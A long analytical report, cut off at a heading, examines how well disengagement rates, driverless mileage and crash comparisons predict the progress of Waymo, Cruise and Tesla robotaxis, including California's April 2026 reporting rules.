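The curves were fairly accurate for the first year, within about a third of the actual figures. In the second year, the Waymo forecast was too high by a factor of seven and the Cruise forecast by a factor of more than three. Cruise was still improving, but the Gompertz curve assumes that failures will run out, so its predicted failure rate falls toward zero much too quickly.

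In September 2026, Hong and two other statisticians reanalyzed the same two years of data in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie 2026). They used a simpler model in which each company's rate changes by a fixed percentage per month. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance alone would produce. Once the researchers widened the margin of error to allow for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. They concluded that they should keep monitoring Waymo and not report progress. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI fell by 7% and 14% a month, both clearly different from zero, while Zoox's rate was flat.

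The later history of these four companies does not fit well with using the disengagement rate as a predictor. Cruise and Pony AI, the two with clear improvement, both later lost permits after crashes. Waymo, whose improvement was too small to detect, was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025.

### What happened to the leaders

IDTechEx used miles per disengagement in its forecasts of when autonomous vehicles would arrive. It had found that the average for the top three robotaxi companies more than doubled every year from 2015 until 2021, when it grew by a factor of 1.5. Waymo's figure for 2025 was 19,234 miles per disengagement. It would have been nearly a million if it had kept doubling every year from 2020.

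Waymo fell in the rankings in 2021 as it was preparing to carry passengers in San Francisco. That year it introduced its fifth-generation system there on a new vehicle, the Jaguar I-PACE (Waymo 2022). In March 2022, IDTechEx noted that Waymo had dropped from the top three to seventh and called Cruise "one to watch," but also noted that Waymo was still getting closer to a commercial service. Waymo opened driverless service in the city later that year. Its driverless cars have since had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurers' safety institute, IIHS.

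Cruise had tested in San Francisco from the start, and its disengagement rate improved every year from 2017 to 2022, by a factor of nearly 80 in total. In August 2023 state regulators allowed it to carry paying passengers around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to a California State Assembly briefing, the DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in late 2024, and in February 2025 Cruise announced that its passenger service would not return.

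Cruise reported no disengagements for the year that included this crash. Its test cars drove 583,624 miles with a test driver and another 2.1 million without one. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) said it was unclear why Cruise, AutoX and Mercedes-Benz had reported no disengagements, and cautioned that the reports did not necessarily mean none had occurred.

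The disengagement rate measures how often a human has to step in, and gives little information about what happens when no human is there to do it. Even if Cruise's test drivers really never had to step in that year, their record would still be a poor guide to the October crash. The driverless car's worst failure came after the first impact, when a test driver would probably have kept it stopped. In Pony AI's 2021 crash, a rare combination of rounding errors made the software shut itself down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. With a test driver at the wheel, the shutdown would probably have been just one more disengagement.

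Technical failure was also not the only reason Cruise closed. A more candid company might have kept its permit after the same crash, and a disengagement rate doesn't measure candor.

### Why the rate moved

San Francisco's streets may explain Waymo's worse rate, as IDTechEx supposed. The city has denser traffic and far more cyclists and pedestrians than the suburbs where Waymo had done much of its testing. In its filing for 2016, Waymo (2016) described cars driving mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View. But Waymo blamed the new Jaguar, according to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a 2022 post on 4brad, the blog of self-driving specialist Brad Templeton. The new streets and the new car came at the same time, so the state's figures can't separate their effects.

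Test drivers also affect the rate. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, counted about 39,000 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and found that drivers started 77% of them. At Waymo in 2023, drivers started 191 out of 212. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier research in which disengagements started by the system became rarer with experience, while those started by drivers remained common. Those researchers took this as a sign that drivers did not trust the cars. Zhao and colleagues point out that as the software improves, drivers may pay less attention and fail to intervene when they should, which would lower the rate further.

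Companies had to decide which takeovers counted. The Robot Report describes a common case in which the driver takes over because the car seems about to fail, and a simulation later shows that it would have coped. Some companies reported such events and others did not. In its first report, Google replayed 69 driver takeovers in simulation and found that only 13 would have ended in contact with another road user or a traffic cone, according to TechYes. Google reported all 69, but a company that reported only the 13 would have shown about a fifth as many driver takeovers for the same driving. Templeton suspected that companies claiming more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to count only true safety events, and that those claiming fewer might not be. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz supplied 61% of the disengagements that Kohanpour and colleagues counted, which probably reflects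 their reporting habits as much as their cars.

Companies also had reasons to want a low disengagement rate. In February 2019, Waymo announced that it had halved its rate and presented the reports as a way for the state to see how well a self-driving car was doing its job (Waymo 2019). When the next year's figures came out, Waymo and Cruise's Kyle Vogt both dismissed the metric, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). A year later, Cruise advertised its 2020 figures, including more than 60,000 miles between "reportable" disengagements in the second half of the year, according to The Robot Report. Its average for all of 2021 was 41,700 miles. The DMV has said that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the rate as a measure of safety is potentially dangerous, because it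 rewards companies for improving the number instead of the car.

Besides moving to easier roads, a company could lower its disengagement rate by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening or by reporting fewer borderline cases. Neither would make the car safer, and late interventions would make testing more dangerous. The public record doesn't show that any company did this deliberately.

People still use the figures carelessly. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) says Waymo improved from about 30,000 to 60,000 miles per disengagement over four years, then converts the 60,000 into a potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell sharply over that period and were 17,311 in 2023. Even with the right figure, the conversion would work only if the ratio of disengagements to accidents were steady. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous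 Vehicles* cites one accident per 178 disengagements in the first reports, but this ratio must depend on what companies choose to count.

### Comparing a company with itself

Defenders of the reports reasonably reply that a company's own rate can show whether its cars are improving, even if nobody can compare it with another company's, because its reporting habits change slowly. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things. But much of that inconsistency disappears if the same team reports in the same way each year. Templeton's post similarly argues that the reports usually reveal little but allow comparisons from year to year.

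Cruise is the best example of the rate tracking a company's improvement. It tested in the same difficult city throughout, and its miles per disengagement rose from 1,214 to 95,900 over five years. The cars clearly became much better at driving with a human watching, even if Cruise also became more selective about what it reported. Waymo's recovery from 2021 to 2025 probably also reflects real improvement with the new vehicle. An engineer who knows which routes the cars took and what instructions the drivers had can sensibly use the rate this way.

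A forecaster also needs the rate to stay comparable for as long as the forecast runs, but a company that is doing well tends to change its vehicle, its city and its kind of service. Waymo changed all three between 2020 and 2022. In the California data, the curves were useful for about a year ahead, which is long enough to plan the next year's tests but too short to predict when a company would remove the driver.

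The reports also did not establish any number of miles per disengagement as enough for unsupervised operation. Waymo took the driver out in San Francisco the year after reporting 7,900 miles per disengagement, while Cruise was opening driverless rides to the public there when its figure was about 41,700.

### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV stopped requiring disengagement reports as part of its largest revision of the rules since 2018. Companies must now report vehicle immobilizations, system failures and total miles traveled in both testing and commercial service, as well as hard braking during tests. The state will collect failure data on commercial driverless service for the first time.

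An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. Each report must give the speed limit, how long the car was stuck, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or stopped on rail tracks. Previously, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The city's emergency dispatchers had to call the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

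A hard-braking event is one in which the car slows by at least 3 meters per second while decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This definition leaves a company far less discretion than the old one, because whether an event counts depends on the car's measurements. The system-failure category, which is closest to a disengagement, covers malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis, so a takeover by a driver who was merely nervous should no longer count.

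Companies will still have some influence over the figures. A car that gets going again with advice from a remote assistant does not meet the definition of an immobilization, so a company with more or quicker assistants may report fewer immobilizations with the same software. Forecasters also cannot join the new figures to the old ones, because they count different events and cover different driving.

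The new rules also require a company to test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can get a permit for driverless testing or commercial service. For trucks and other vehicles over 10,000 pounds, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a driver, and another 500,000 without one before commercial service. Even if an ordinary car covered its 50,000 miles without a failure, the 3/F rule would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once every 17,000 miles.

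## Waymo's driverless miles, crash rates and expansion

Waymo's driverless cars now cover 50,000 miles, the distance California requires before driverless testing, in a little over two hours. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, but its cars did not finish their first million driverless miles until early 2023. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in those miles that a human driver would typically have reported to the police.

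### Miles, cars and cities

Waymo has published a running total since then.

| Data through | Total driverless miles | Miles added per week since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | – |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0.2 million |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | 0.4 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 1.6 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3.4 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 3.9 million |
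| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3.9 million |

The second and third totals come from articles in The Verge, which TechYes (2023) and thevergetoday reposted. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the September 2025 total, and Chowdhry (2026) gives the December total. The 2026 totals come from Waymo's safety page and cover only Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In late October, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

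Waymo's weekly distance rose about ninefold between early 2024 and early 2026, then stayed flat for a quarter. Midway through that quarter, Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months, which may partly explain why growth paused.

In 2024 Waymo had around 300 cars in San Francisco and another 300 in Phoenix. By September 2026 Bloomberg estimated more than 1,200 in the Bay Area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists these estimates along with those for ten smaller markets. The whole fleet had about 4,000 cars in October. Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report that Reuters summarized in *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026). It fell short of an earlier fleet plan, never putting most of the minivans it ordered in 2018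 on the road.

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five existing areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Counts of its cities in November range from 13 to 15, depending on how each source divides metropolitan areas.

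This growth costs far more than it earns. Joshua Hong reported in Fortune (*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026) that Alphabet's division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division includes other ventures, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. But Waymo's miles can keep growing at this rate only while investors and lenders are willing to pay for them.

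### One million rides a week

Waymo's cars gave 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Based on that growth, eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million a week by early 2026. Waymo itself aimed to reach a million by the end of 2026.

The most reliable recent ride count is for California, where companies report their trips to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. California has a little under 60% of the cars on Bloomberg's list. If the cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo was giving somewhat more than 600,000 rides a week nationally.

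That is well short of eWeek's projection, more than half a year after the projected date. To meet its own target, Waymo would have had to add about 60% in three months. Doubling the fleet to 8,000 might supply enough cars, but the number of cars isn't the only limit. California's September figure was just 8% above its April peak, even though the fleet had kept growing, and in November Waymo left the freeways again. A million rides a week by New Year looks unlikely. (Herger's title raises the possibility of four million trips a month, or about 930,000 a week. Each car would have to give half again as many rides as the California cars do.)

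### Testing Stewart's extrapolation

Robin Stewart asked in *Autonomous vehicle timeline* (February 2025) when cars that need no attentive driver would become mainstream. Stewart estimated that Waymo's fleet drove 27 million miles in 2024 and assumed this was a quarter of all such driving in the United States. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year, so by this estimate about one mile in 30,000 was autonomous. If the autonomous mileage tripled every year, it would approach the national total around 2034. If it grew by 75% a year, Waymo's average from 2014 to 2024, it would do so around 2044.

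Stewart based the tripling on Waymo's yearly mileage, which grew from 100,000 in 2014 to about 8 million in 2019. That growth is actually a factor of 2.4 a year, and using it moves the earlier date to about 2036.

Waymo drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026. If it drives as many in the second half, the year's total will be 200 million. Starting from 27 million miles in 2024, tripling every year would give 243 million in 2026, and 75% annual growth would give 83 million, so Waymo has stayed much closer to tripling. But Stewart's starting figure of 27 million was an estimate. If the true figure for 2024 was 40 million, mileage has grown about 2.2-fold a year since.

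Waymo's growth in recent quarters is less encouraging. Its driverless mileage grew by 14% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 2% in the second, while tripling in a year requires 32% a quarter and the slow curve requires 15%. In California, mileage grew by 18% in the third quarter and was nearly double the figure for a year earlier, but most of the added driving was without passengers.

Either date also requires a very large fleet. A Waymo car covers roughly 50,000 miles a year, so driving 3.2 trillion miles a year would take about 64 million cars. Starting from the 20,000 planned for the end of 2027, a fleet that tripled every year would reach that size in about 2035. Manufacturers would have to build more than 40 million robotaxis in the final year.

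Stewart's forecast also sets no level of capability that driverless cars must reach before they spread. It treats their spread as a matter of time, as if a system that works in Phoenix will work on an icy road in Vermont once there are enough cars. Waymo's published crash data come from places with little or no snow, and the coming winter will be its first with public service in Denver.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

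Waymo's own safety researchers produce the main comparison, using methods they published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The crash reports are public because a federal order requires companies to report even slight contact, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The human crash rate takes more work to calculate. The researchers start with police-reported crashes and total miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human data, while a collision with a Waymo car adds only one to Waymo's. They then weight each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there, since crowded districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes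 that the US road-safety regulator estimates are not reported to the police.

The results through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles. The interval in the last column assumes, as Waymo does, that the company's crashes occur randomly at a steady rate. It also treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
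| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be due to luck, but the choice of benchmark could matter more. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The reduction also depends on how often local human drivers crash. Waymo's injury-crash rate is a little lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but the reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco because human drivers in San Francisco have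 more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

Waymo does best in crashes that involve no other vehicle, with 2 injury crashes against 72 expected, and nearly as well at intersections, with 15 against 404. It does worst in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Rear-end collisions were 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. Software can do little about an inattentive driver coming up from behind, so more miles probably won't reduce the rate of such crashes below a certain level.

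### Objections to the comparison

Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The largest gap concerns deaths, because Waymo hasn't driven far enough to get a significant result from comparing fatal crashes separately. In the summer of 2026 it passed the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a fleet that kills nobody, and companies have reported two deaths in self-driving crashes to the federal regulator since 2021. Waymo also drove those miles with many versions of its software. In place of road data on deaths, it offers simulations. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other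 driver.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the change from today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly tested the objection using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the gap, but the comparison doesn't address drunk driving.

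A robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passenger, which must lower the injury count somewhat. But empty seats don't seem to explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82%.

Waymo's staff or partners took part in all of these studies, so other evidence is useful. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. This is consistent with Waymo's results, which show a smaller advantage for milder crashes. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only 57% fewer police-reported ones.

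None of this covers freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a comparison.

### Whether the crash rate held as the miles grew

Waymo's advantage has barely changed while its driverless mileage grew twelvefold.

| Total driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | – | 84% | 73% |
| 56.7 million | 85% | – | – |
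| 170.7 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220.6 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The first row comes from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, the second from eWeek and the others from Waymo. Each row includes all the miles in the rows above it, so the figures may look steadier than they are. A bad quarter would hardly change the figures for a total of 271 million miles.

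Crash counts in Alvarez (2026) imply that Waymo had about 155 injury crashes in its first 220.6 million miles, through March. By June it had 183. The roughly 28 new crashes in the latest quarter's 50.7 million miles make a rate of about 0.55 per million, down from 0.70 before. Waymo seems to have had no new serious-injury crashes that quarter. Human drivers would have had eight or more over the same distance. These differences are rough because Waymo sometimes revises its data, but they give no sign that its safety is getting worse. State data are consistent with this, as Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions of any kind per million miles in California in the third quarter, the lowest of the seven quarters on record.

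Waymo was also driving in harder places. In a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the company stressed that the results had held up as it added airports and Atlanta. A steady crash rate on a harder mix of roads means the software got better, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the adjustment for location only partly captures how difficult a place is.

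### Which came first, the miles or the safety

Waymo's driverless miles and its abilities, however measured, rose together. The driving may have improved the system, but another explanation is that Waymo let its cars drive more because it already judged them safe.

The timing suggests that Waymo's cars became ready for driverless service mostly through supervised and simulated miles. Waymo opened the service to the public more than two years before its cars had driven a million driverless miles, so those miles cannot have prepared them for it. The reduction in injury crashes was also already 85% at 7.1 million miles, although Waymo calculated that figure with an earlier benchmark. If the cars had since learned mainly from driverless miles, the early ones should have been much more dangerous than the recent ones.

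Waymo follows the same order. Before it releases a new version of its software, it tests that version against preset criteria and sets out the evidence in a document called a safety case. It calls the crash data "retrospective validation", a check on a release decision it has already made. A version that fails the tests carries no passengers and adds no miles to the total.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists design lessons from the company's driverless miles, the first being that cameras alone are not enough. But that lesson is about which sensors to put on the car, and a fleet with only cameras could drive ten times as far without gaining what a laser sensor adds.

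Waymo's mileage total depends partly on what the company already believed its cars could do, and also on how many cars it could afford and where regulators let them drive. The total is a poor predictor of when the cars will become capable, because it rises after they already are.

### Stalls, remote staff and the freeway ban

The crash figures look so good that a forecaster might consider the problem solved in Waymo's cities. Some failures hardly register in them.

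Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic signals. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark signals better. The crash comparison counts a stopped car only if another vehicle hits it. A blackout can stop hundreds of cars at once, and a bigger fleet means a bigger jam, but growth models usually assume that failures are independent. City officials had already complained about blocked lanes in January 2023, when the San Francisco County Transportation Authority described stops lasting from minutes to hours.

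Waymo's cars also rely on remote workers, who supply information while the software goes on driving. Waymo points to an outside audit which found that this still counts as autonomous driving. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one for every 206 miles. Waymo's test cars in the state went 19,234 miles between disengagements in 2025, but those are a different kind of event. The rate of remote-assistance stops was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so for now stops are increasing in proportion to miles driven. If the rate stays the same, 20,000 cars would stop for help about 13,000 times a day.

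Waymo still relies on people on standby, but they now work remotely. One remote worker can serve many cars, so the service may well be profitable, but two quarters of data are too few to tell whether the software is becoming less dependent on these workers.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On November 5, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press. In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

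That reply is true, so no crash rate could have predicted the ban. The DMV acted because of what might happen when a car drives into a lane full of workers. It could impose such a narrow restriction because the April 2026 rules let it limit a company's roads, hours or fleet size. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the whole permit. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to send data describing how it has fixed the problem.

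Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The first, from May to the end of July, coincided with a fall in California rides, which averaged about 9% fewer a week in July and August than in June. Waymo's operating domain shrank twice in 2026, while its cumulative driverless miles, which cannot fall, kept rising.

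### Miles with nobody aboard

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Some empty miles are unavoidable because taxis have to drive to their next fare. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may be preparing new territory, and that the freeway pause may have left cars poorly distributed. The share is similar to Waymo's earlier record, since California's figures for 2023 to September 2025 also imply about 47% without passengers. It had been falling before the latest rise, which reversed about half of that decline.

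Miles driven without passengers are nearly as useful as miles with them for judging safety, because the car faces the same traffic, but counting them is misleading when judging how fast driverless transport is spreading. Waymo's total California mileage rose 18% between the second and third quarters, while the number of rides fell 3%. The average ride lengthened from 3.93 miles to 4.25, so the distance driven with passengers rose by about 5%.

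## Tesla's thresholds of fleet miles and in-car computing power

Waymo's driverless cars cover about 3.9 million miles a week. In April 2026 Tesla's customers drove that far roughly every three hours with FSD switched on. Tesla's claim that data will solve self-driving rests on this difference in mileage.

### The case for a customer fleet

A fleet meets rare situations in proportion to the miles it drives. If a hazard turns up once every 100 million miles, Tesla's fleet, at 29 million miles a day, would meet it about twice a week, and Waymo's driverless fleet would meet it about twice a year. Waymo's test cars in California, which drove 3.3 million miles in the last reporting year, would meet it about once every 30 years. Tesla's fleet now drives more than 10 billion miles a year, enough to meet about a tenth of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's harder example.

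Customers also do some of the sorting that Liu and Feng said developers need. When a customer grabs the wheel, the takeover marks a moment when a person disagreed with the software, and engineers can look for similar recordings. In his 2016 plan, Musk called this approach "massive fleet learning" and expected it to make cars ten times safer than manual driving. At a Tesla event in April 2019, Karpathy used a handful of unusual cases to explain why the company needed real-world data, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). Simulation is a weaker substitute on this view, because engineers can simulate only the hazards they have thought of. If the network also generalizes from one hazard to similar ones, training on these moments should reduce its failures in unusual situations until it fails less often than human drivers.

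Tesla's large fleet meets more rare events on the road than smaller companies' fleets can. It is less certain that Tesla's cars will learn to handle a hazard because they have met it. The cameras must have recorded the hazard clearly, the car's computer must be able to run a network large enough to use the lesson, and the new version must not get worse at something else. Supervision also hides some of the evidence, because once a customer takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next.

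### Six billion miles, then ten

When Musk gave the figure of 6 billion miles for regulatory approval in 2016, he said fleet learning was running at just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, Tesla would have reached 6 billion in January 2022, and a growing fleet should have got there sooner. Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles* reported that Musk was still using the figure in 2022. When Tesla's total reached 1 billion, Teslarati thought a much larger fleet could easily supply the rest. In October 2025, Elluswamy announced a total of more than 6 billion miles on FSD, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

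Tesla took more than nine years to cover a distance that should have taken five and a half at its stated rate of 3 million miles a day. The most likely reason is that the daily rate and the later total include different kinds of miles. Musk wrote in the same 2016 plan that Autopilot's total would soon exceed twice 89 million miles, the average distance between road deaths. At the stated rate, Tesla would have collected that many miles in two months, but Autopilot had been on the road for about nine. Most of the "fleet learning" miles were therefore probably driven by humans while the car recorded.

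The same ambiguity affects the 10 billion miles of January 2026. Journalists took Musk to mean the FSD counter on Tesla's website, which reached 10.03 billion in early May. His words were "training data", and he never said which miles qualify. There are at least three other readings:

- Every mile that any Tesla drives. Tesla had delivered 9.2 million cars by March 2026, and these must cover tens of billions of miles a year, so it would have passed the threshold long ago.
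- Only the recordings that engineers actually train on. Tesla doesn't publish that figure, which must be far smaller.
- Only miles on recent software. In its shareholder reports, including Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company separates miles on version 12 and later from older ones. Version 12 began replacing hand-written driving rules with a single neural network.

Musk was also arguing about Nvidia's prospects, as CleanTechnica noted, so he may have meant the number of miles a newcomer would need. With the threshold this loosely defined, no one can say on what date Tesla reached or missed it. The plainest reading is still that he meant the miles on the counter, since 10 billion would have been an odd figure to choose if Tesla were already far past it or nowhere near it.

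Tesla's own robotaxis also fit the claim poorly. According to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the company expanded its area of unsupervised passenger rides in Austin in the first quarter of 2026 and began such rides in Dallas and Houston in April. Both happened before the fleet's mile counter reached 10 billion. Tesla therefore did not need 10 billion miles to drive unsupervised in a small area, and reaching that total has not been enough for unsupervised driving everywhere.

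### The robotaxi miles

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat who could reach some of the controls. According to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), Tesla then moved the monitors into chase cars, and later dropped the chase cars but kept the ability to control a robotaxi remotely on occasion.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla's running total | Growth since the previous figure |
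|---|---|---|
| July 22 | 380,000 unsupervised miles | – |
| September 3 | 1 million unsupervised miles | about 17% a week |
| September 30 | nearly 2 million unsupervised miles | about 19% a week |
| December 2 | more than 10 million "autonomous" miles | unknown |

Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla did not say how many of the 10 million miles were unsupervised, or whether they include testing before paid rides began. A rough estimate from the earlier figures puts the unsupervised total on December 2 at about 9 million if it kept growing at September's pace, or under 5 million if it grew by 10% a week. The fleet could have driven enough to reach the higher estimate, since the 1,300 cars that Kothari cites from a public tracking site would need to average only about 100 miles a day each to add 8 million miles in nine weeks. Anywhere from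 about half to nearly all of the 10 million miles could therefore have been unsupervised.

Ten million unsupervised miles would be more than double the 3.9 million injury-free miles that the 3/F rule requires, but Tesla would have to publish both the mileage and the injuries to show that it had met the rule.

Tesla has published little about either. In July its AI chief reported "zero notable incidents" in the 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Dow objects that government documents listed at least 17 incidents by May. Both claims could be true, because the government reports cover the whole robotaxi service, and a human was aboard for most of its early miles. The Austin cars had driven about 800,000 miles by February, more than twice the unsupervised total in July.

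Those 800,000 miles produced 14 reported crashes, or 17.5 per million miles. Electrek calls this about four times the human rate in similar urban conditions, but human drivers don't report minor contact as robotaxi companies must. Waymo is a fairer comparison, with a recent rate of 6.0 collisions of any kind per million miles in California. With only 14 crashes, Tesla's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 29, which is still above Waymo's. The cities and reporting rules differ, and the comparison covers only Tesla's first eight months, because its software has changed since.

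### Miles between interventions

Tesla does not publish its intervention figures, so outsiders rely on Elias Martinez's website TeslaFSDTracker.com, which collects reports from Tesla owners. These reports do not come from a random sample of drivers or roads, and each owner decides which interventions were critical, meaning that the takeover prevented something dangerous.

In January 2025 Musk praised the site's figures for highway driving. *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that miles per critical intervention on highways rose from 85 with the 12.5 versions of the software to 724 with version 13.2, within half a year. In cities they rose from 21 to 40.

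Hetzner doesn't give the dates that a continued trend would imply, but a forecaster could easily have calculated them. The table assumes that each distance keeps multiplying by the same factor every six months. Its two possible thresholds are Waymo's 17,311 miles per disengagement in 2023 and the 526,000 miles that human drivers cover per reported crash.

| Roads | Version 12.5 | Version 13.2 | Reaches 17,311 miles | Reaches 526,000 miles |
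|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85 miles | 724 miles | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| City | 21 miles | 40 miles | 2029 | 2032 |

The highway curve would have supported Musk's hope of unsupervised driving within the year, but the city curve, from the same website and the same two versions, would have contradicted it. The highway curve's starting point is also misleading, because Tesla switched highway driving from hand-written rules to a neural network at the end of September 2024, and some of the 12.5 versions predate the switch. Hetzner reports that the improvement looks much more linear when measured from after the switch. The jump came mostly from this single change of method, so it would be a mistake to expect another one every six months.

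The curves were wrong about where driverless cars would arrive first, as well as when. Most AI experts expected highways to come first, according to Hetzner, and the tracker's distance between interventions was 18 times longer there. But Tesla removed its monitors on low-speed city routes and has largely kept its robotaxis off highways. Waymo also opened on suburban streets years before it offered freeway rides. A slow car in trouble can usually just stop, but stopping is much more dangerous at 65 miles per hour. That danger probably mattered more to both companies than how often a human would have to intervene.

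Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on. If FSD needs a critical intervention every few hundred miles, as the tracker's figures suggest, the difference between the two rates is largely due to the humans supervising it.

### Which computer would be enough

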